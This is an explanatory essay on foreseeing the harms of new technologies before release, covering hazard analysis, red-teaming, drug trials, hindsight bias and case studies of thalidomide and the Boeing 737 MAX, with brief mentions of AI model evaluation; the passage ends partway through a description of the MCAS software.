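# Anticipating the harms of new technologies before release, from medicines and aircraft to AI

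## What it means to foresee a harm, and how foresight can be judged

Companies that make medicines, aircraft and AI models, and their regulators, try to find out what harm a product could do before people use it. Drug companies run trials, aircraft engineers search designs for possible failures, and AI developers hire people to attack a model before its release. These methods differ in what they can find and how much they cost. Comparing them requires a common vocabulary and a way to score predictions after the event, and the scoring is harder.

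### Harm, hazard, risk and misuse

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards. A portable fan heater can illustrate the terms.

*Harm* is the burn, the house fire or the death. ISO/IEC limit the word to damage to people's health, property or the environment. AI products can also violate people's privacy or mislead voters, so a wider sense that includes damage to rights and society suits them better. A *hazard* is a state or property of a technology that can lead to harm under some conditions. The heater's glowing element is a hazard even if it never burns anyone. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The likelihood depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the damage.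 For the heater, that means how many hours it runs close to cloth, how often a towel slides onto it, and whether somebody is awake to smell the smoke.

The *intended use* of a product is the use its instructions describe or, if it has none, the use people generally understand. The heater is meant to stand upright in a clear space and warm a room. People also dry socks on it. This is *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use that the maker did not intend but could have expected from ordinary human behaviour, including that of children and of old or disabled people. Running the heater in a tent probably qualifies too. Pulling out the element to build a pottery kiln probably does not, but this is a judgement about how people behave, and engineers can get it wrong. The definition for medical devices, which Serbia's standards institute (ISS) reproduces in *reasonably foreseeable misuse*,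 also covers intentional misuse. The EU's Machinery Directive already obliges manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, as the German workplace-safety body KAN explains in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, and newer laws extend similar duties to some AI developers.

The ISO/IEC guide also sets an order of work. The assessor identifies the likely users, then the uses and misuses, lists the hazards, estimates each risk, reduces any risk that society would not tolerate, and repeats the process. Design changes come before guards, and guards before warnings. On a heater, for example, an element that cannot get hot enough to ignite cloth protects every owner, whereas a grille can break and few people read the label that tells them not to cover the heater. The guide defines a "safe" product as one that protects people from *recognised* hazards, so even this process depends on someone recognising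 the hazards first.

### Three ways of looking

*Hazard analysis* is a structured search through a design for ways it could cause harm. Engineers can begin it before the product exists. For a fan heater, they go through the drawings part by part and ask what would happen if the fan stopped while the heating element stayed on, or if the thermostat stuck. They can also start from a harm, such as a fire, and work back to the combinations of faults that might cause it. The search costs much less than a recall. But the analysts have to assume how parts and people will behave, and a wrong assumption passes unnoticed into every later step.

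In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce harm. For example, someone testing a heater might drape a towel over it, block its inlet with a pillow, and plug it into an overloaded extension lead. One success proves that the harm can happen, but not how often ordinary customers will cause it. Red-teaming also misses attacks that no tester thought of.

*Pre-market testing* means the trials or measurements that a product must pass before its maker may sell it. Suppose the maker lends the heater to 300 households for a winter. The families use it however they like, so the trial may reveal a use that no engineer had imagined. But a trial of this size can miss rare defects. If the heater set fire to one home in 100, the chance of seeing no fire in 300 homes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trial would almost certainly miss a defect that sets fire to one home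 in 100,000.

AI developers use versions of all three. A *pre-deployment evaluation* is any test of a model that informs the decision whether to release it. Some harms will escape every method, and Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complains in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* that companies use this as an excuse for not looking. He recommends some inexpensive sources of ideas: records of what went wrong with similar products, scenarios written by future users, and deliberate changes to the maker's own assumptions. For example, imagining a social network funded by subscriptions, which would have no reason to keep people scrolling, helps designers notice how a network that depends on attention could encourage addiction.

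### Collingridge's dilemma

Every check before release happens when people know least about the product. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this as a general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that they seldom do. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

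Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see those problems, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

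Collingridge had little faith in better prediction. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo at little cost. *Staged release*, in which a maker releases a product in steps and reviews the results before taking the next one, fits this advice. So does *post-market monitoring*, the collection of evidence about harm once a product is in use.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that a developer cannot decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Prediction has a role unless developers are totally ignorant, in which case they might as well choose at random. The objection seems right, but it does less to weaken the rest of Collingridge's advice, which includes keeping several technical options open and choosing designs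 that still perform when people make errors. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his other arguments. Knowledge about a class of similar decisions can also help people avoid big mistakes with a technology they do not yet understand.

Since 1980, the harms of new technologies have proved easier to control than the dilemma alone would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes most of the successes to new products whose dangers were already familiar: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." A fan heater with a novel motor still hurts people through heat and electric current, which engineers understand well. Civil aviation succeeded even though its dangers were less well understood, because competent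 organisations run highly standardised machines with several layers of protection and learn from small failures. Control has proved harder where the mechanism of harm is itself new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse capability with no clear boundary. General-purpose AI models fit at least the last two descriptions.

### Four possible outcomes

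A check before release can turn out in four ways for any particular harm.

| Outcome | What happened | Example with the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | Someone identified the harm before release, and the maker prevented or reduced it. | Testers knock the heater over and it scorches the carpet. The maker adds a switch that cuts the power. |
| Miss | A harm occurred that the checks before release did not identify. | Dust clogs the inlet after three winters and the motor catches fire. Nobody had tested an old heater. |
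| Unheeded warning | Someone identified the harm before release, and the decision-makers did not act. | An engineer reports that towels ignite. Managers ship the heater unchanged, and a towel ignites. |
| False alarm | The predicted harm would not have occurred even without precautions. | The maker adds a shield to protect people with pacemakers. Later measurements show that the heater's field was far too weak to matter. |

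Each harm gets its own score, so a single product can receive all four. A miss and an unheeded warning need different remedies, so better tests would help with the dusty motor, while managers who listen to their engineers would help with the burning towel.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a European volume on early warnings, concludes that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that nobody acted on. Critics of precaution often claim that false alarms are common. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and counted a case only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called Southern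 corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unresolved.

Four false alarms in 88 cases is better read as a minimum, partly because the definition is strict. It excludes unresolved cases, although some of them will presumably turn out to be false alarms. It also excludes cases where a company holds back its own product for no good reason, because no regulator acted. False alarms can also cause harm, as the swine flu campaign did when it led to some deaths.

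### Scoring with the answer in hand

Anyone who sorts past predictions into these categories already knows what happened, and so may be subject to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once it has occurred. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in experiments on Israeli students, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

The students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group wasn't told which ending was true, and each of four other groups was told that a different one was. All five groups then estimated the probability of each ending, given the passage. Students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those told that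 the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% among students who weren't told an ending and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In every one, students who were told an ending rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students also interpreted the evidence differently. Those who had heard of a British victory gave much more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks. Similarly, an old memo about burning towels can stand out after a fire from the hundred other memos around it.

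Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimates of its likelihood by 9.2 points on average. Another 94 students had to guess how uninformed students had answered, a task close to an accident investigator's, and knowing the ending raised their estimates by 8.7 points.

The same effect can change a verdict on whether someone took enough care. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford students a case about a city drawbridge. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Of the students asked to decide before any flood, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. A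 judge's instruction to imagine other outcomes made no measurable difference. The students decided alone, and a planning meeting differs from a trial, so the gap in real courts may be smaller or larger.

Hindsight bias seems real, but its size in any given case is uncertain. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on the subject, in fields from medicine to terrorism. The evidence from direct replications is more limited. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. One part of the bias can also appear without another. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable once they knew the outcome, but their memory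 of their own predictions still shifted towards it.

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* offers some support for the second idea. Participants judged an outcome to be 59% likely in hindsight, then 49% likely when the experimenters asked them for a judgement in foresight.

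Outcomes should count for something when judging foresight. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically what an outcome reveals about the earlier odds. If one of the first thousand heaters burns down a house, the maker's estimate of one fire in ten million was probably wrong. Whether the maker could have known that is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is documents from before the release, such as the hazard analysis, the test results and the engineer's memo. For an AI model, they include the *system card*, in which the developer reports its tests at release.

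### Harms that never happened

Successful prevention is hard to measure because it leaves no incident to count. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired computer systems that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Government and industry in the United States spent about $100 billion on the work, according to *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Mussington, 2002). Afterwards, people were still arguing about whether it had averted a catastrophe or the fears had been exaggerated. A prevented harm and a false alarm look the same from outside, since in both cases people took precautions and nothing happened.

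A comparison can sometimes show whether a precaution prevented harm. Engineers can test a heater without a tip-over shutoff switch by tipping it over in a laboratory. Investigators can also look for a place that went without the precaution. West Germany, for example, sold the sedative thalidomide, while the United States did not approve it. For many products no such comparison exists, so any judgment of foresight has to stay provisional.

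The ten cases that follow include disasters, harms that somebody caught, and fears that came to nothing, so that we can weigh what a method finds against the consequences of its mistakes. A collection of disasters alone would make every method look useless and every worried engineer look right, because it would contain only failed checks and justified warnings.

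## Thalidomide and the testing of medicines

On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in West Germany. The file went to the agency's newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had started work six weeks earlier. Her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, she recalled in a memoir on the FDA's website. Merrell had five tons of the drug in American warehouses, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science* (Warsh, 2018).

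Since 1938, companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress introduced this rule after a raspberry-flavoured medicine containing antifreeze killed 107 people, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* recounts. But the law gave the FDA only 60 days to object before a drug was automatically approved.

### What the application lacked

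All three people who reviewed the file found gaps. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German papers. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, saw that animals tolerated huge doses but asked how much of the drug they had absorbed. Kelsey read reports from about thirty doctors who had tried thalidomide on patients, and thought many were testimonials rather than studies. She declared the application incomplete, which paused the review deadline. Merrell sent more studies, and she rejected those too. She understood the company's frustration, but WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her as saying that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs".

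Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. Leslie Florence, a doctor in Aberdeenshire, described four patients who developed numbness, tingling and cramps after taking thalidomide for 18 months or more. The patients improved when they stopped the drug, but did not fully recover. Kelsey found this a strange side effect for a simple sleeping pill. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it to her. In May she complained to him in writing that the company had not been forthright, and reminded him that the burden of proof "lies with the applicant", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

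The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. A few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. She also knew that a fetus handles drugs differently. During the war she had found that rabbit embryos could not break down the malaria drug quinine. More recently, doctors had learned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol could poison small babies, and that some hormones prescribed to prevent miscarriage had masculinised baby girls. Merrell's only study of thalidomide in pregnancy covered the last weeks. The company declined to do another but offered to put a warning on the label. In her memo of 26 September 1961, reproduced in KevinMD's *how one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019), Kelsey recorded her concern about "the possible effect on a fetus" and noted that Murray wanted to have the drug on sale by Christmas.

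Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because nobody had shown that it was safe. She did not predict that it would cause birth defects. According to her memoir, she and her colleagues were "not thinking in terms of absent arms or legs necessarily" and worried more about the nerve damage. She was very surprised when Murray telephoned on 30 November to say that the German maker was withdrawing the drug over birth defects.

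She was also lucky. Had Merrell submitted thirty competent studies of adults with insomnia, the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide by mid-November 1960, before Florence's letter appeared. Such studies would not have shown whether the drug harmed a fetus. The application's poor quality delayed the decision long enough for evidence to arrive from countries where people were already taking the drug.

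### The countries that approved it

The German company Chemie Grünenthal had launched thalidomide in November 1957. Companies sold it in 46 countries, and doctors prescribed it for morning sickness as well as sleep. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). Many had hands growing almost directly from the shoulder, and others had damaged hearts, ears or eyes. The drug causes these malformations only when taken between about the 20th and 36th day after fertilisation, so Merrell's study of late pregnancy could not have revealed them.

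Doctors took years to connect the drug with the births. *The History of Thalidomide*, a chapter written in defence of animal research, gives the sequence. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a child with the limb defect and found no similar case in the German literature. By August 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that such defects had become ten times as common in his city. Another paediatrician, Weicker, had found that 5 of 20 mothers mentioned thalidomide, but he stopped suspecting the drug because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births. In Sydney the obstetrician William McBride delivered three affected babies within five weeks and persuaded his hospital to stop using the drug on 13 June. He warned the local representatives of Distillers, the British distributor, but his report did not reach the London office until 21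 November, five days after Lenz had written to Grünenthal.

Grünenthal had also received reports of nerve damage from April 1959. Yet when a neurologist asked about it that autumn, the company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". The reports were a warning sign, but no authority was collecting them, and the company had a reason to play them down.

Thalidomide also harmed children in the United States. Smithsonian magazine reports that Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,200 doctors for "testing", and that they gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. The company told many of these doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. It had named only thirty or forty investigators to the FDA. The agency eventually traced 17 affected children in the country, about half of whose mothers had obtained the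 drug abroad.

### Could animal tests have revealed the harm?

Grünenthal's researchers had given mice more than 5,000 milligrams of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight without killing them, and concluded that it was almost harmless. They never measured how much of the drug reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, suspected that the animals were absorbing very little. He later tested a finely ground version in sugar solution, like a syrup that Grünenthal was selling for children, and found it highly toxic to mice.

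Nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before people took it. *The History of Thalidomide* argues that this was careless even by the standards of the 1950s. In 1954 a researcher named Berger had published tests of another sedative, meprobamate, in which he mated rats that had been eating the drug for weeks and examined their young. Once doctors suspected thalidomide of causing birth defects, another researcher, Somers, gave it to pregnant rabbits, and in April 1962 he reported offspring with shortened front legs. An earlier article with the same title (2002) concludes that more extensive animal tests could have prevented the disaster.

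Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009), in *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, disagree. Researchers have since tried thalidomide on roughly 10 strains of rat, 15 strains of mouse, 11 breeds of rabbit and 8 species of primate, among other animals, and have produced malformations only occasionally. They argue that before the drug's effects on people were known, a toxicologist could not have known which animal's results to trust. Almost any compound will deform some fetus at some dose, so one bad result in rabbits might have meant little. They add that the animals that reacted had received 25 to 150 times the human dose.

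Biologists can now explain much of why thalidomide harms some species and not others. The drug attaches to a protein called cereblon, which helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. In *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, Donovan, An and colleagues (2018) showed that the cell then destroys SALL4, a protein that limbs need to develop. This happens in humans, other primates and rabbits, but not in rodents. People who inherit one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene have defects very similar to those caused by thalidomide. *Unlocking a dark past* explains that mice have two protections, one in their cereblon and one in SALL4 itself. Mice show no classic thalidomide malformations even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, whereas half a milligram per kilogram is enough to harm a human embryo, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked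 Thalidomide Embryopathy*.

So a rat test like Berger's would probably not have shown missing limbs. It might well have shown small litters, because about twenty papers in the two years after the withdrawal reported that rat embryos died in the womb. That would have been a reason to look further, much as the nerve damage was for Kelsey. The objection about dose looks weak, since Somers found that 150 milligrams per kilogram gave rabbits only three times the blood level of a human patient. But Shanks and colleagues are right that choosing the rabbit is easy in hindsight, and nobody can show that the tests available then would have revealed the danger, only that they could have.

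Regulators responded by requiring tests of effects on reproduction in two species, usually a rodent and a non-rodent, as *Beyond Body Weight* describes. Testing in a second species makes researchers more likely to detect a harmful drug, but also more likely to mistake a harmless drug for a harmful one.

### The 1962 law and the three phases

Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to strengthen drug regulation had stalled in Congress when the *Washington Post* reported in July 1962 how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. Both houses soon passed the bill unanimously. The Kefauver–Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to obtain patients' consent before testing an unapproved drug on them. They also ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug. Some people want a similar approval system for AI models.

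Rules issued in 1963 gave the FDA control over drug trials. Before giving a new drug to anyone, a company had to submit its chemistry, its animal results and a plan naming the doctors involved. It also had to report alarming side effects immediately. These rules directly addressed Merrell's casual distribution of thalidomide. The requirement to prove effectiveness had less to do with thalidomide, because the drug was an effective sedative and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the 1938 law.

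Testing now usually follows the sequence below. The numbers of people are typical and vary with the disease.

| Stage | Who receives the drug | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Several species, including pregnant females | Poisonous doses, organ damage, many birth defects | Harms specific to humans, and symptoms an animal cannot report |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | How the body absorbs and clears the drug, and common immediate reactions | Effects on sick people or after long use |
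| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients at expert centres | Signs that the drug works, a suitable dose, common side effects | Rare or slow harms |
| Phase III | Several hundred to about 3,000 patients at many clinics | Whether the drug works better than a comparison treatment, and fairly common harms | Harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000, slow harms, and harms to people whom the trial excludes |

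This is a form of staged release, but volunteers can still die in the early stages. Shortly before Kelsey moved to South Dakota in 1952, two volunteers at the university there died after injections of morphine-like drugs. One of the compounds was much stronger than the other, and the staff may have mixed them up.

Even the largest trials make drugs look safer than they are in ordinary use. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, notes that trials enrol fairly similar patients and often begin with a run-in period, when researchers can drop people who tolerate the treatment badly or forget to take it. Doctors then prescribe the drug to patients who are older, sicker and taking several other medicines.

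### How many patients a trial needs

Some harms escape because the trial is too small. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of patients. The chance that *n* patients all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for the 300 borrowed heaters. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

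When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 patients take the drug and none has liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 1,000. If a drug harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no cases in a trial of that size, and the drug would injure about 1,000 people if a million took it.

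Now suppose that the true rate is 1 in 5,000. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (0.9998)ⁿ.

| Patients in the trial | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 45% |
| 15,000 | 95% |

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Running trials of 15,000 patients for every drug would cost far more and take longer, and a rare disease may not have that many patients. AI developers are also limited by sample size when they estimate rare failures from test conversations.

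The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that doctors will recognise the case when they see it. They would probably suspect the drug if a young, healthy volunteer's liver failed, but a heart attack in an elderly patient is common enough that they could easily miss the connection. If 1% of such patients have a heart attack each year without the drug and 1.5% have one with it, a one-year trial with 500 people in each group would have about five heart attacks in one group and seven or eight in the other, a difference that often arises by chance. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which increased the risk of heart attacks, was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003, the year before its withdrawal.

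Thalidomide was different because its harm was common among the people it could affect. McBride put the rate of multiple severe abnormalities at almost 20% among babies whose mothers took the drug in pregnancy. If he was right, following only 14 such pregnancies would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected baby. His estimate rested on few births, and the rate must depend on when the women took the drug. Still, even a trial of a million men would not have revealed these abnormalities. Merrell distributed the drug to over 600 pregnant women, which could have revealed a great deal if anyone had kept proper records. But a careful trial in early pregnancy would itself have harmed babies, which is a strong reason to test drugs on pregnant animals first.

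### What turns up after approval

Modern trials still miss some harms. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety, new "boxed" warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and public safety communications. Of the 222 drugs, 71, or 32%, had at least one such event, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years. Only three of the events were withdrawals, and the rest were warnings or communications.

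Lexchin counted withdrawals in Canada, where companies or regulators removed 22 of the 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2%. Safety was clearly the reason for 19 of the withdrawals. The withdrawn drugs stayed on the market for a median of 1,271 days, about three and a half years. The antipsychotic remoxipride lasted 231 days, whereas regulators took 21 years to act on the cancer risk of synthetic salmon calcitonin. Half of the 22 drugs had received no serious safety warning before their withdrawal. The proportion withdrawn hardly changed over the two decades, so these figures give no sign that screening improved.

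Later safety actions look much more common for cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA accept indirect evidence of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, when a disease is serious. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Two left the market for safety reasons.

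The difference between 69% and 32% does not measure how much more dangerous these drugs are. Mooghali and colleagues counted ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, which make up most of their total and which Downing and colleagues left out. Mooghali and colleagues also had no comparison group of cancer drugs with traditional approval. And people find more when they look harder. Of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39.

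A regulator can be right to approve a drug that later needs a new warning. The warning usually means that the trials missed or underestimated a harm, but the drug may still help far more people than it hurts. If a medicine prevents one death in every 50 patients and causes liver failure in one in 5,000, the FDA should approve it, and doctors should hear about the liver failure as soon as anyone detects it. A withdrawal is better evidence that the approval was a mistake, though the regulator may still have correctly judged the evidence available at the time.

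Thalidomide is back in use for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for complications of leprosy, with strict checks that patients are not pregnant. The drug is as dangerous to an embryo as it was in 1960, but doctors know about the danger and can usually control it. Control is weaker in Brazil, where some leprosy patients have shared their pills with people who did not know the risk. Such sharing is a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Vargesson reports that it has led to a new generation of affected children.

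### The cost of delay

Testing also harms people when it delays a drug that would have helped them. These victims are hard to identify because a death from an untreated disease is not recorded as a result of the approval process. A regulator is more likely to face a public inquiry for approving another thalidomide than for delaying a good drug by two years. Critics argue that this makes regulators too cautious.

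The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had more than halved after 1962. Peltzman used the demand for new drugs that did appear to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth, and compared this with what patients saved by not buying useless drugs. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their drug purchases.

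The law was probably responsible for part of the American decline, but not all of it. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that research productivity also fell in Britain, which had no equivalent law at first, though it fell further in the United States.

Another reply is that many of the older drugs did not work. The 1962 law required the FDA to check the effectiveness of drugs already on sale, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The number still on sale makes it hard to accept Peltzman's view that doctors and patients soon abandoned useless drugs without help, although a count of products is weak evidence of how many people were taking them.

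Thalidomide is weaker evidence for the 1962 law than the law's history suggests. The 1938 law was enough to keep the drug off the market, so the requirement to prove effectiveness has to be justified mainly by the useless drugs it keeps out. The 1962 law's controls on trials are easier to defend, because they might have spared most of the children whose mothers took Merrell's samples.

Later work suggests that the FDA could review drugs faster without giving up the tests. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from drugs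 that stayed on sale.

Regulatory deadlines may create risks of their own. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The study cannot show why. Perhaps reviewers finish the straightforward cases early and rush the difficult ones to meet the deadline.

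## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumptions inside a hazard analysis

A trial of 3,000 patients will probably reveal a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. Airliners have to be much safer than that, and no test programme is long enough to prove that they are. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion flying hours without a particular fault to show, from flying alone, that it occurs less than once in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore calculate the risk by working out which faults could cause a crash and how often the parts involved fail, and they use simulators and test flights to check some of their assumptions.

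The results are usually excellent. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine foreign authorities, puts the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. But on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a wrong sensor reading caused software to push the nose down. Boeing's engineers had considered that the software might activate by mistake and put this failure in one of the milder severity classes.

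### How severity determines the design

Before an American airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show the FAA that the design meets the safety rules. An early step is the *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked at the wrong moment, and give each failure a severity class. Each class has a maximum average probability per flight hour. These are the customary limits:

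| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control or less backup, or clearly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, pilots who may be too overloaded to cope, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

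The class determines how much redundancy the design needs. One good sensor may be enough if its failure is classed as major, but a hazardous failure often requires a second sensor or a monitor that detects bad readings. The rules also forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure. If engineers choose too mild a class, they can do all the later work correctly and still build a dangerous aircraft.

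Engineers can draw a *fault tree* to check a design against its limit. They put the harmful event at the top and work down to the faults that could cause it. Failure mode analysis goes the other way, starting with the parts. An AND gate means that the event happens only if all the faults below it happen, so engineers multiply the faults' probabilities, provided the faults are independent. An OR gate means that any one fault is enough, so engineers can roughly add the probabilities when they are small.

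To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that software pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high, and that each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per flight hour of giving a falsely high reading. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10 million chance that a bad repair makes two sensors wrong at the same time.

| Design | Calculation | Chance of a false activation per flight hour |
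|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two independent sensors that must agree (AND) | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two sensors that must agree but share a cause of failure (AND, then OR) | 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ | About 1 in 10 million |

The second sensor still makes a false activation about 100 times rarer, but engineers who overlooked the shared cause would expect it to be 100,000 times rarer.

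A tree can include people too. Suppose the one-sensor aircraft crashes only if the software activates falsely AND the pilots fail to correct it. If pilots fail once in 1,000 such events, the chance of a crash is 1 in 100 million per hour. But suppose the bad sensor also sets off several alarms, which confuse the pilots so much that they fail half the time. The chance becomes 1 in 200,000 per hour. The sensor is then a shared cause of both failures, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent understates the chance of a crash.

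### What the software did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It originated in Boeing's competition with Airbus, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, which dates from 1967. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher to make them fit.

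The engines' new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the MAX's nose was high, the engines tended to push it higher. In a tight, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column slacken when they should have felt smooth resistance. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software.

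The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both crash investigations because Boeing had designed the aircraft in the United States. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how the original version of MCAS worked:

1. MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
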